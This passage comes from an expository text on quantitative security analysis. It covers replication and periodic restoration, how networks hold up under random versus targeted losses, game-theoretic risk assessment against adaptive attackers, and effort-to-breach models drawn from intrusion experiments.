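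The mean lifetime does not show that replication helps early on. Four machines are more likely than one to survive any period shorter than 0.264/λ, because two breaches are unlikely in so short a time. If one machine lasts a year on average, replication helps for missions of up to about 96 days and hurts after that. For three machines the crossover comes at 0.69/λ, when each machine has a one-half chance of having been breached, which is the same threshold as in the majority vote.

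The simultaneous attacker does so well because attacking more machines takes no extra effort. An attacker who divided a fixed amount of effort among the healthy machines would need 1/λ for each breach, and the four machines would again last 2/λ. Automated password guessing fits the simultaneous model, especially if an alarm limits the number of wrong guesses per machine, because four machines then allow four times as many guesses. A lone impostor who must talk their way into several distant buildings fits the sequential model.

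### Diversity and periodic restoration

The lifetimes in the table hold only if breaching one machine doesn't make the next breach easier. Operators try to ensure this through diversity, for example by randomising the internal instructions of each copy of a program so that code injected into one copy fails on another. Brandão and Bessani assume that diversity works and do not measure it. If one exploit worked on all four machines, and the attacker searched for it on all of them at once, the system would fail at the first success, after an average of 0.25/λ. Full diversity more than doubles that to 0.58/λ, which is still shorter than the average lifetime of a single machine.

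Periodic restoration changes the result more. Suppose the operator wipes all four machines and reinstalls clean software at fixed intervals of length Δ. The attacker now has to breach two machines within the same interval. Four machines form six pairs, so for short intervals the chance of this is about 6(λΔ)². Dividing by Δ gives a failure rate of roughly 6λ²Δ, which the operator can reduce by restoring more often.

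With λ at one breach per year, the four machines have a 14% chance of surviving a year without restoration. Restoring them ten times a year raises this to 61%, and a hundred times a year to 94%. A single machine stays at 37% however often the operator restores it, because its first breach is already a failure and a fresh copy is as easy to breach as an old one. Restoration can still improve a single machine's availability by shortening an intruder's stay.

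The reinstalled software has to differ from the old version, or an attacker can break back in with the same exploit. Operators may restore machines one after another to keep the service running, but then there is no moment when the whole system is certain to be clean, and a fast attacker can keep more than f machines breached for long periods. Brandão and Bessani compared several ways to use four machines and found that, when restoration is slow, a simpler design keeps the service available for more of the time than replication does. In that design, one machine runs the service while the other three prepare its replacements.

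A fixed schedule also ignores any evidence of an attack. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) treats intrusion tolerance as a two-level game, in which one controller decides when to restore each replica and another decides how many replicas to run. Hammar tested the resulting strategies in simulation and on an emulated network.

### Random and targeted losses in networks

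Redundancy can also mean having more than one path through a network. Network reliability is the probability that a chosen set of sites, called terminals, can still reach one another when components fail at random. In the classical model, only links fail. Lena, Robledo and Romero (2017), in *A Hostile model for network reliability analysis*, also let the sites between terminals fail. All failures in their model are random and independent, so it has no opponent despite its name. For a map of Uruguay's national telephone network, with each link and intermediate site working 99% of the time, their two improved simulation methods estimated a 1.6% and a 2.3% chance that the terminals lose contact.

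Connectivity is the smallest number of components whose loss separates the terminals. A network with connectivity k therefore survives any k − 1 failures, whatever their cause. Suppose the payment service can join two data centres with one cable that has a 0.01% chance of being out of order on a given day, or with two cables on separate routes, each with a 5% chance. Both cables in the pair are out together 0.25% of the time, so accidents disconnect the data centres 25 times as often with the pair as with the single cable. But a saboteur who can cut any one cable can disconnect the data centres only if they rely on the single cable.

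Networks with the same connectivity can also differ in reliability. A ring of sites stays connected if it loses any one link but splits if it loses any two, so an attacker who can cut two links can split a ring of any size. If links instead fail independently, each with probability 1%, a ring of four links splits with probability 0.06% and a ring of ten with probability 0.43%.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared random and targeted losses in much larger networks. They generated two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had a similar number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, so most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. They then removed nodes either at random or in order, starting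 with the most connected.

Removing 5% of the nodes at random from a scale-free network did not change the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it, and at 18% the network had broken into many small clusters. Random losses do little harm because they mostly hit nodes with few links. In a small scale-free example with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes were directly linked to more than 60% of the network, compared with 27% in the evenly wired version.

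They repeated the experiment on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average path length, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. The network broke into fragments when targeted removal reached about 3%. A sample of 325,729 web pages did so at 6.7%.

Later theory explains the tolerance of random losses. In a large random network with a given distribution of links, the share of nodes that must fail at random before the network falls apart is

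r = 1 − 1/(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1),

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Hubs make ⟨k²⟩ very large and push r towards 1. In an evenly wired network with four links per node on average, ⟨k²⟩ is 20 and r is 0.75. Albert and Barabási's review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002), which presents this formula, also reports that evenly wired networks break up sooner under targeted removal than under random removal, though later than scale-free ones. The 2000 paper, to which the journal *Nature* published an *Erratum* (2001), had given a threshold of 28% for both kinds of removal in the evenly wired network.

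### Does the result apply to the real Internet?

Each node in the 2000 Internet map was a whole network under one administration, such as an internet provider. Removing a node therefore means shutting down that whole network, which is far harder than disabling one router. Popular accounts nevertheless presented the result as an "Achilles' heel" that would let attackers split the Internet by disabling a few routers.

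Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, argued that the network of routers has no such hubs at its centre. A router can process only a limited amount of data, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Providers put routers with many slow links at the edge, where they gather traffic from users, and routers with a few fast links in the core. The published map of Abilene, an American academic network whose core joined routers in 11 cities, shows this pattern.

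To test how much the arrangement matters, they built model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were arranged differently. A network based on Abilene carried about 118 times as much traffic as one with hubs at its centre. They then removed routers one by one, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage, and rerouted the traffic. The hub-centred network was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted, but the Abilene-like one still carried more traffic after substantial damage than the hub-centred one did intact. These networks are small and simplified, and the hub-centred one is an extreme case, but because both have the same distribution of links, they show that a network's vulnerability cannot be inferred from that distribution alone.

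Alderson, Doyle and Willinger (2019), in *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”*, trace the mistake to a reversed implication. If new nodes prefer to link to well-connected ones, the network develops both a power law and central hubs, but other processes produce a power law without central hubs. They complain that the publications behind the original claim had over 10,000 citations by July 2019 and that nobody had retracted it. They are defending their own earlier work, but their objection is sound for routers. It does not undermine the calculations from 2000 as results about what happens to the provider map and the web sample when nodes disappear.

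Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real fragility is to components that "fail on", such as hijacked computers that keep running and send harmful traffic. Its protocols cope much better with components that "fail off", routing around those that drop out of the network by accident or through an attack. The distinction resembles the one between Byzantine and crash faults. A flood of requests from hijacked computers can make the payment service unreachable for its customers while every cable and router on the map still works, so an analyst who counts only lost components would record no failure.

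## Assessing risk when the attacker responds to the defence

Knowing how much harm an attack would do is not enough to decide which defences to buy, because the operator also has to judge how likely the attack is. Security agencies often combine the two judgements in one formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability that somebody attacks within a stated period, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If the payment service puts the chance of an attack on its data centre this year at 10%, the chance of success at 50% and the loss at £2 million, multiplying the three gives a risk of £100,000 a year. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this formula to assess chemical plants, and other analysts have applied it to computer security and to terrorist attacks on farming.

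### Estimates that change the threat

Multiplying three averages gives the average loss only if the factors vary independently. Attackers tend to choose targets that are both weak and valuable, so the factors rise together and the formula can substantially underestimate the risk, as Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009) point out in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*. Suppose the payment service stops 90% of frauds on an ordinary day but only 10% during maintenance, one day in ten. A fraudster who knows the schedule makes one attempt, worth £10,000, on each maintenance day and none on other days. The average threat is 0.1 attempts a day and the average vulnerability is 0.18, so the formula gives an expected loss of £180 a day. The true expected loss is £900 a day (0.1 × 0.9 × £10,000).

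Measuring vulnerability only on the days when attacks happen would correct the arithmetic, but the result would depend on the attacker as well as the target. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some level p. Patient attackers set p high, so they wait longer and succeed more often. Two assessors could therefore correctly report different vulnerabilities for the same building if they assumed different attackers.

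Unlike a flood forecast, which has no effect on the rain, a threat estimate can change what it predicts. If a high estimate leads the operator to post guards, the attacker may go elsewhere, and the estimate turns out to be wrong because the operator acted on it. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, which are probably too difficult, and carries out the third. Any ranking the experts produce will be wrong in the same way. A less confident attacker might instead trust the experts and attempt whatever they rank as most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would be as accurate as theirs.

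Analysts often estimate the benefit of a new defence by recalculating the risk with one target's vulnerability lowered and the threat unchanged. Bier and colleagues argue that this overstates the benefit, because the attacker can switch targets. They suggest that if the United States had installed equipment to sterilise anthrax in every post office, attackers might have used Federal Express instead. Guikema's chapter in the same book reviews terrorism research suggesting that attackers do switch, for example from hijackings to assassinations when governments concentrate on deterring hijackings.

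### A game with two sites and one guard

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets analysts calculate the threat instead of assuming it. For example, suppose a defender has one guard for two sites, the first worth 3 and the second worth 1. The attacker can hit one site, and neither side sees the other's choice beforehand. An attack on the guarded site causes no loss, while an attack on the unguarded site destroys its full value.

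| Defender's loss | Attacker hits first site | Attacker hits second site |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at first site | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at second site | 3 | 0 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the guard is always at the first site, the attacker will hit the second. The defender should then move the guard there, after which the attacker will hit the first. The defender does better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that the guard is at the first site. An attack on the first site then causes an expected loss of 3(1 − p), and an attack on the second causes an expected loss of p. Raising p reduces one loss and increases the other, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

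3(1 − p) = p, and so p = 3/4.

The expected loss is 0.75 whichever site the attacker hits.

The attacker must also be unpredictable. If the attacker hits the first site with probability q, the defender's average loss is 1 − q if the guard is at the first site and 3q if the guard is at the second. The two losses are equal at q = 1/4, where each is again 0.75. The attacker therefore hits the less valuable site three times as often, because the guard is usually at the other one. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

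Suppose an analyst records the attacks for a year and puts their frequencies into the risk formula, with a vulnerability of 1 for an unguarded site. The first site has a risk of 1/4 × 1 × 3 and the second has a risk of 3/4 × 1 × 1, which both come to 0.75. The formula gives no reason not to post the guard permanently at the second site, where most of the attacks happen. If by chance 80% of the year's attacks had hit that site, the figures would be 0.6 and 0.8, and the formula would recommend the move. But once the guard stays at the second site, the attacker can hit the first every time, and the loss rises from 0.75 to 3. (The difference, 2.25, is the exploitability of the new arrangement.)

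The game also shows the error in re-running an analysis with a fixed threat. With no guard, the attacker hits the first site and the defender loses 3. A permanent guard there reduces the loss only to 1, because the attacker moves to the second site. An analyst who assumes that the attacker will keep hitting the first site wrongly predicts a loss of zero.

### The dispute over terrorism

Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis to study accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended its use for terrorism after criticism from a committee of the US National Research Council. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural hazards, since both estimates depend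 on the analyst's current knowledge. They did not deny that terrorists adapt, and they discussed game theory as a tool that may help with intelligent adversaries.

Brown and Cox replied that the attacker's knowledge matters more than the analyst's. In their main example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. An analyst who compares the two chances of success predicts plan B and defends only against it.

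But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. The attacker uses plan B if it will work, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise tries plan A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 lives, or 540,000 on average. The weaker defence against both plans saves 800,000 lives whenever either plan succeeds, which has probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so it saves 576,000 on average. The table gives expected deaths under the same assumptions, and adds the case in which the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A if both will work.

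| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Strong against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The conventional analysis is right if the attacker learns nothing more. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that is the moderate defence against both plans. It leads to 60,000 more deaths than the conventional choice if the attacker learns nothing more, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker can investigate both plans.

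The other main example is a case of Simpson's paradox. A defender has records of 1,100 type A attacks, of which 46% succeeded, and 1,011 type B attacks, of which 11% succeeded, so type A appears more dangerous. The attackers know that some of their teams are elite and others ordinary. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary teams succeeded in 5% and 10%. Type A had the higher overall success rate only because elite teams carried out most of those attacks. If stronger defences against type A made every team switch to type B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The figures are invented, and the 91% comes from only 11 attacks, but the example shows that even accurate records of past attacks can lead a defender to choose the wrong defence.

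Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for facts that only the terrorists know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also cited Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts' probability judgements about political conflict tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell's letter had mentioned an American crisis-warning system with a target of 80% accuracy, and Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that very simple models could come close to that target. A model that only predicts that current conditions will continue can score well while missing every new outbreak of conflict.

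Brown and Cox are right that the formula cannot be trusted to rank defences against an informed attacker. Their examples do not show how often it ranks them wrongly in practice, and large terrorist attacks are too rare to determine this by comparing results. Bier and colleagues take the more moderate position that risk analysis is still necessary. A game-theoretic model requires the probability that each attack succeeds against each defence, and reliability models can provide it.

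### When the defender moves first

A full game-theoretic analysis may have to include what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Bier and colleagues favour a simpler model, known as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice and makes a best response. The defender finds the most damaging attack against each affordable defence, then chooses the defence for which that damage is smallest. If two sites are worth 3 and 1 and the defender can guard only one, guarding the first leads to a loss of 1 and guarding the second to a loss of 3, so the defender guards the first.

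Hiding the guard's position reduces the defender's loss from 1 to 0.75, so secrecy is worth 0.25 in this game. It can be worth much more. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) modelled a person trying to cross the border near Yuma, Arizona, without being detected. Adding checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible to the infiltrator, raised the chance of detection from 4% with existing security to 11%. One hidden field of sensors and two surprise roadblocks on the infiltrator's preferred route raised it to 60%. They warn that this advantage would not last, because infiltrators would eventually learn of the trap.

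Models of infrastructure usually need a third step, because operators reroute oil, traffic or power after an attack. The defender chooses a defence w, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack x, and the operator then chooses the cheapest way y of running what remains. The defender's problem is therefore

min over w, max over x, min over y, of cost(w, x, y).

### The k components whose loss does most harm

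In these models an attack usually disables a set of up to k components, where k is the attack budget. Worst-k analysis finds the set whose loss does the most harm after the operator has adapted. Power companies routinely do this for k = 1 when they check that a grid can meet all demand after losing any single component.

Ranking components one at a time does not reliably identify the set whose loss does the most harm. Suppose the payment service reaches 40% of its customers through one cable and the other 60% through a pair of cables, either of which could carry all their traffic. An attacker who can cut only one cable does the most harm by cutting the single cable, but an attacker who can cut two does the most harm by cutting the pair. If the operator can armour only one cable, it should armour the single cable against the first attacker. Against the second, it should armour one of the pair,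 which limits the loss to 40% of customers instead of 60%.

Brown and colleagues applied the three-step model to a test grid with 48 nodes and 69 power lines, assuming that the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could make eight invulnerable. There are about 865,000 ways to choose four lines and 8.4 billion ways to choose eight, so trying every combination is impractical. Instead, a program starts with one defence, calculates the worst attack on it and puts that attack on a list. It then finds the best defence against the listed attacks, adds the worst attack on that defence to the list and repeats. The loss estimated from the list may be too low but never too high, since the list may omit more damaging attacks. By choosing a particular defence, the defender can guarantee a loss no greater than that from the worst attack on it. When this guaranteed limit equals the estimate, the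 program has found the best defence.

With no defences, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, at $1,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand. If a planner took the natural step of protecting the four lines in that attack, plus the best choice of four others, the attacker's best response cost $538,192 an hour. The best defence protected only two of the original four lines and reduced the cost to $421,028. The attacker's best response to this defence used none of the original four lines, although two were still unprotected.

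These figures also show that a planner who assumes a fixed threat can greatly overestimate the benefit of a defence. If the planner had tested the first plan by running the original attack again, the attack would have done no damage, since all four of its targets were now invulnerable. The plan would have appeared to save $915,023 an hour, but it actually saved $376,831.

### Four ways to read the same data

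Expected loss, failure probability and worst-case loss can each favour a different defence, even when everyone agrees on the data. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) explains this with a framework that starts from a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. The consequence can be a number, such as the energy not supplied to customers, or a pass or fail against a threshold. The likelihood can be a probability or a possibility. Probabilities add up to 1 over all scenarios. Possibilities are numbers between 0 and 1, at least one of which must equal 1, and the possibility of a group of scenarios is the largest in the group instead of the sum.

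| | Consequence as a number | Consequence as pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood as probability | Risk, e.g. expected loss | Reliability, e.g. probability of failure |
| Likelihood as possibility | Adversarial, e.g. worst-case loss | Safety, e.g. surviving any single failure |

The formula with threat, vulnerability and consequence belongs in the top left of this table, and worst-k analysis belongs in the bottom left.

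Eisenberg and Alderson illustrate the differences with a small power grid that has four possible states.

| State | Probability | Unserved energy (MWh) | Contribution to expected loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.849 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate blackout | 0.100 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Large blackout | 0.050 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Severe blackout | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The operator can afford one of three designs. Design 1 prevents the moderate blackout, design 2 the severe one and design 3 the large one. Loss-of-load probability here means the probability of an outage of 20 MWh or more.

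| | Expected unserved energy (MWh) | Loss-of-load probability | Worst-case loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| Design 1 | 2.0 | 0.051 | 1,000 |
| Design 2 | 2.5 | 0.050 | 20 |
| Design 3 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Design 1 has the lowest expected unserved energy, design 2 the lowest worst-case loss and design 3 the lowest loss-of-load probability. Design 3's result depends on counting an outage of exactly 20 MWh as a failure. Eisenberg and Alderson's two formulas for the threshold are inconsistent on whether to count it, but they do so in their results. If only larger outages counted, the severe blackout would be the only failure, and design 2 would also have the lowest loss-of-load probability.

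The safety measure uses possibilities, which are the probabilities divided by the largest of them, 0.849. The large blackout then has a possibility of 0.06 and the severe one 0.0012. Safety is the highest possibility of any failure, and design 3 is also the best by this measure. In a second example, with five states and possibilities set independently of the probabilities, a different design is best under each of the four measures. The difference in expected loss is tiny in that example, at 3.00 MWh against 3.05.

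The framework explains why the measures disagree, but its adversarial measure only picks the worst scenario from a fixed list. It does not model how an attacker responds to a new defence, so the analyst has to make sure the list includes whatever the attacker might do next. Dividing accident probabilities by 0.849 is also a poor way to judge what an attacker could do, because a saboteur may be able to cause a blackout on purpose however rarely it happens by accident. Eisenberg and Alderson let analysts leave out scenarios whose possibility falls below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.001 keeps the severe blackout, but 0.002 removes it, and the worst-case measure then switches from design 2 to design 3.

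### Objections to planning for the worst

Real attackers make mistakes and often know less than these models assume. Bier and colleagues accept that some game-theoretic models require unrealistic calculating ability, and that the theory has predicted behaviour poorly in several standard experiments. Brown and colleagues respond that an attacker who knows less, or who carries out the plan badly, can do no more damage than the model predicts. The defender may still miss a chance to reduce the expected loss further. In the game with two sites, guarding the first site three quarters of the time gives an expected loss of 0.75, even against an attacker who chooses a site by tossing a coin. Always guarding the first site would reduce that to 0.5, but the loss would be 1 if the attacker noticed and attacked the second site.

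Guikema describes a compromise in which attackers choose each option with a probability proportional to its expected value to them, so they make mistakes but prefer better targets. Against such an attacker, the best defence in the two-site game is to guard the first site 83% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.71. Even an accurate model of the attacker's mistakes would reduce the loss by only about 6% in this case.

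Defenders also rarely know what attackers want. Guikema notes that minimising the largest possible loss is generally not the best strategy when the two sides value different things. Suppose the attacker wants publicity, values both sites equally, and so attacks whichever is guarded less often. A defender who knew this could guard the first site 51% of the time and lose only 0.51 on average, because the attacker would choose the second. But if the attacker wanted to do as much damage as possible, the same plan would lose 3 × 0.49, or 1.47. The three-quarters rule loses 0.75 in both cases, and the defender can work it out without knowing the attacker's values.

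A more serious objection is that planning for the worst can waste money. A planner who minimised worst-case loss would choose design 2 for the power grid even if the severe blackout had a probability of one in a billion. Defender-first models usually take the defender's budget as given, so they can misallocate it but can't show whether it should be larger or smaller. Brown and colleagues point out that some improvements, such as alternative shipping routes in a supply chain, cost little. For more expensive ones, a planner can calculate how likely the worst case would have to be to justify the cost. Design 1 saves 1.5 MWh on average, and design 2 saves 1,000 MWh times the probability of the severe blackout, so design 2 has the lower expected loss once that probability exceeds 0.0015. The planner only has to judge whether attackers could raise the probability from 0.001 to more than 0.0015,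 which doesn't require a precise threat estimate.

The results can also depend heavily on k, as the example with three cables showed, and the defender usually has to guess its value. The defender can instead repeat the calculation for many values of k. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) did this in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, using a model of the Soviet rail network of about 1955, which could carry 163,000 tons between two chosen points. With no defences, cutting four sections of track reduced the capacity to about 50,000 tons, and cutting seven reduced it to zero. With the best six sections to protect made invulnerable, just over 80,000 tons of capacity remained after four cuts, and about a fifth of the original capacity remained after ten.

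Sometimes a defence works for every k, the number of components attackers destroy. Brown and colleagues studied the Louisiana part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, an emergency store of crude oil. Attackers could stop all deliveries by destroying its two storage sites. If the operator protected a central group of pipelines and pumps, attackers would have to destroy at least seven other components to cut deliveries by more than half. Protecting everything within ten miles of the two storage sites would preserve three quarters of the system's capacity, however many components attackers destroyed elsewhere.

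## Measuring attacker effort instead of operating time

Counting the components an attacker can destroy works for pipelines and railways. Breaking into a computer system mostly takes working time, skill and money, so its operator can ask how much of these an attacker needs to succeed. This quantity, effort to breach, plays the same role in a security claim as time to failure does in a reliability claim.

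### From operating hours to attacker effort

In the early 1990s, evaluators graded computer security largely by the safeguards designers had built in, using scales such as the one in the US Department of Defense manual nicknamed the Orange Book. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that a higher grade does not guarantee better resistance to attack in use, just as good development practice does not guarantee a reliable program. They proposed measuring how systems behave under attack and looked for a security counterpart to each term in reliability theory.

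| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Failure | Breach (the system departs from its security requirements) |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Conditions of use | The attackers and their behaviour, together with normal use |
| Operating time | Attacker's effort |

Reliability is measured over operating time, which has no obvious counterpart in security. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced it with attacker effort, which can include money, hours, experience and ability. A system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach, so a clean record may show only that nobody has tried. Attackers can also practise for months on their own copy of the software, and those months don't count towards the target system's operating time. A bribe takes no time, and its chance of success depends on its size.

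Let E be the effort an attacker needs to achieve the next breach. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system resists an attack of effort e. The mean effort to breach is the average of E, which equals the area under the curve R(e). If the payment service suffers breaches at a constant rate of one per 400 hours of attack, R(e) is exp(−e/400), the exponential form that applies to random failures at a constant rate. The service then has a 90% chance of resisting a 40-hour attack and a 37% chance of resisting a 400-hour one.

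To estimate the chance of a year without a breach, the owner needs two models, one for breaches per unit of effort and one for effort per unit of time. If a breach takes 400 hours of effort on average and fraudsters spend 60 hours a year on the service, the chance is exp(−60/400), or 86%. If a newspaper story attracts ten times as much effort, the chance drops to 22%, even though the service is no easier to breach.

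The average effort per year isn't enough for this forecast. Suppose nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a gang spends 600 hours. The average is still 60 hours a year, but the chance of a year without a breach is now 92%.

Littlewood and colleagues studied only breaches per unit of effort. They considered resistance to a given effort a more natural property of a system, and thought data on effort over time would be hard to get and would vary greatly between applications. A model of effort over time is also an estimate of the threat, so it can change when the operator acts on it.

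### Difficulties that the proposal's authors raised

A constant breach rate would let engineers reuse most of reliability theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why the rate might rise or fall. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the chance of success per hour should fall as those ideas run out. They also learn from failure, which should raise it. In the blind search for the one failing payment amount, for example, the chance of success per try doubles once half the amounts have been ruled out. The two effects might roughly cancel, but only experiments could show whether they do.

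Another problem is that R(e) may never fall to zero, because some systems might resist unlimited effort. The mean effort to breach is then infinite, even if the system is probably weak. Suppose the payment service has a 99% chance of containing a flaw that takes ten hours to find and a 1% chance of containing none. Its mean effort to breach is infinite, even though it has only a 1% chance of resisting an 11-hour attack. Reporting the probability of resisting a stated effort is therefore safer than reporting the mean.

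It is also unclear how to add up the efforts of different attackers. If they work independently and succeed at the same constant rate, ten attackers who spend 40 hours each are as dangerous as one who spends 400. Littlewood and colleagues called this assumption very naive. Ten beginners may all try the same few ideas, while a team that divides the work can try more ideas than its members would separately.

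Attackers and owners also value events differently, and neither sees everything. A fraudster who has ruled out half of the payment amounts has not breached the system but could sell the list to somebody else. Once a vulnerability has led to one breach, further breaches through it may take almost no effort, so E covers only the first breach through each vulnerability. The owner may miss some breaches. Littlewood and colleagues suggested comparing the breaches an owner notices during a test with those that happened, to find out how far to trust the owner's impression in normal operation.

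The hardest problem may be that attackers invent new attacks, so nobody can list them all in advance. An input distribution, by contrast, can in principle cover every input a program might receive. The probability of an attack that nobody has imagined yet can rise from zero as attackers become familiar with the system. Littlewood and colleagues thought the approach could still work, since accidents also produce inputs that owners failed to anticipate. They recommended starting with systems of modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches to test the theory.

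### Students as attackers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to collect such data. The students attacked 22 Unix workstations that shared one file server while other people used them for their normal work. The attackers were final-year master's students who had a strong interest in computers and ordinary accounts on the system. The researchers planted no vulnerabilities. They monitored the attacks and asked the students to report what they did and why.

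Effort was hard to define even in this small setting. The researchers believed that it should combine an attacker's education, skill and experience with the time, money and other resources spent. They had no formula for combining these, so they recruited students with similar expertise to reduce the effect of differences in skill.

In a larger experiment, 12 pairs of students attacked a networked Unix system and achieved 59 breaches. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) divides an attack into three phases, using data from the Chalmers experiments. Attackers achieve little in the first phase, while they are learning about the system. In the second, the standard attack phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. Once those methods run out, they must innovate, and they again rarely succeed. During the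 standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if the breach rate were constant. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply to that phase.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if all 59 breaches had come from the standard phase, they would be too few to reliably distinguish a constant rate from one that falls by a third whenever effort increases tenfold. The idea of three phases also came from the same data used for the fit. And students who have permission to attack don't have to fear being caught, which is a major deterrent for a real intruder.

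Later researchers nevertheless relied on the Chalmers figures because they had few others. For *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues needed the average time an attacker who already has a suitable tool takes to compromise a system. They started with a figure of about four hours for a pair of students. They could not tell whether this meant four hours in total or each, and "somewhat arbitrarily" settled on eight hours.

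In their model, the time to compromise a component depends on the attacker's skill. They assumed that new vulnerabilities appear about every 30 days and that a working tool follows in 5.8 days on average. An expert can use every vulnerability, while a novice can use only 15% of them. Their formula gives the following averages for a component with no known vulnerabilities.

| Attacker | Share of vulnerabilities the attacker can use | Mean time to compromise (days) |
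|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 193 |
| Beginner | 30% | 92 |
| Intermediate | 55% | 46 |
| Expert | 100% | 21 |

The shares come from one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the ninefold difference between novice and expert shows that "days to compromise" means little without a description of the attacker.

McQueen and colleagues applied the model to an industrial control system before and after a security upgrade that removed 86% of its vulnerabilities. The easiest route for an attacker ran through a component that lost only 42% of its vulnerabilities, and the time needed to compromise it rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. Counting the vulnerabilities removed greatly exaggerated the improvement, as with counting software faults.

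### Malware on company computers

The largest test of whether times to compromise follow an exponential distribution used calendar time. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), Holm analysed 203,025 malware intrusions that security software had detected on 261,757 computers belonging to one company. A Pareto distribution, which has a much longer tail than an exponential, fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion better than the exponential did, and a log-normal distribution better fitted the time between intrusions. Computers that had already suffered intrusions also tended to suffer the next one sooner.

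These results do not rule out a constant rate for each computer. If such rates vary between computers according to a gamma distribution, the time to first intrusion follows a form of the Pareto distribution exactly. Differences between computers could also explain the shorter times after earlier intrusions. Suppose half of the computers suffer one intrusion a year on average and the other half one every ten years. The average rate is 0.55 a year. Among computers that suffer an intrusion in the first year, 87% belong to the high-risk half, so their average rate is 0.88, even though no intrusion has weakened any computer. The same selection effect makes it hard to tell whether AI agents fail at a constant rate during long tasks. Holm's distributions are still the better choice for a company that wants to predict its next alarm, because it has to plan for all its computers together.

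Malware alarms also measure something different from the Chalmers experiments. Most malware spreads automatically, so its author puts almost no effort into any particular victim. The time until an alarm depends heavily on what employees click on and how much malware is in circulation. A targeted attacker chooses the victim, may prepare for months and tries not to set off alarms, so the most successful intrusions may be missing from Holm's data. A company with few alarms could therefore still be easy to break into deliberately.

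### Effort along a chain of privileges

Attackers often reach their target in several steps, gaining access to one account and using it to reach another. Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, represent these steps as a privilege graph. Each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user, and each arrow is a vulnerability that lets someone with one set of privileges obtain another. The analyst weights each arrow by the effort needed to exploit it, then calculates the mean effort to security failure (METF), the average effort an attacker needs to get from a starting point to the target.

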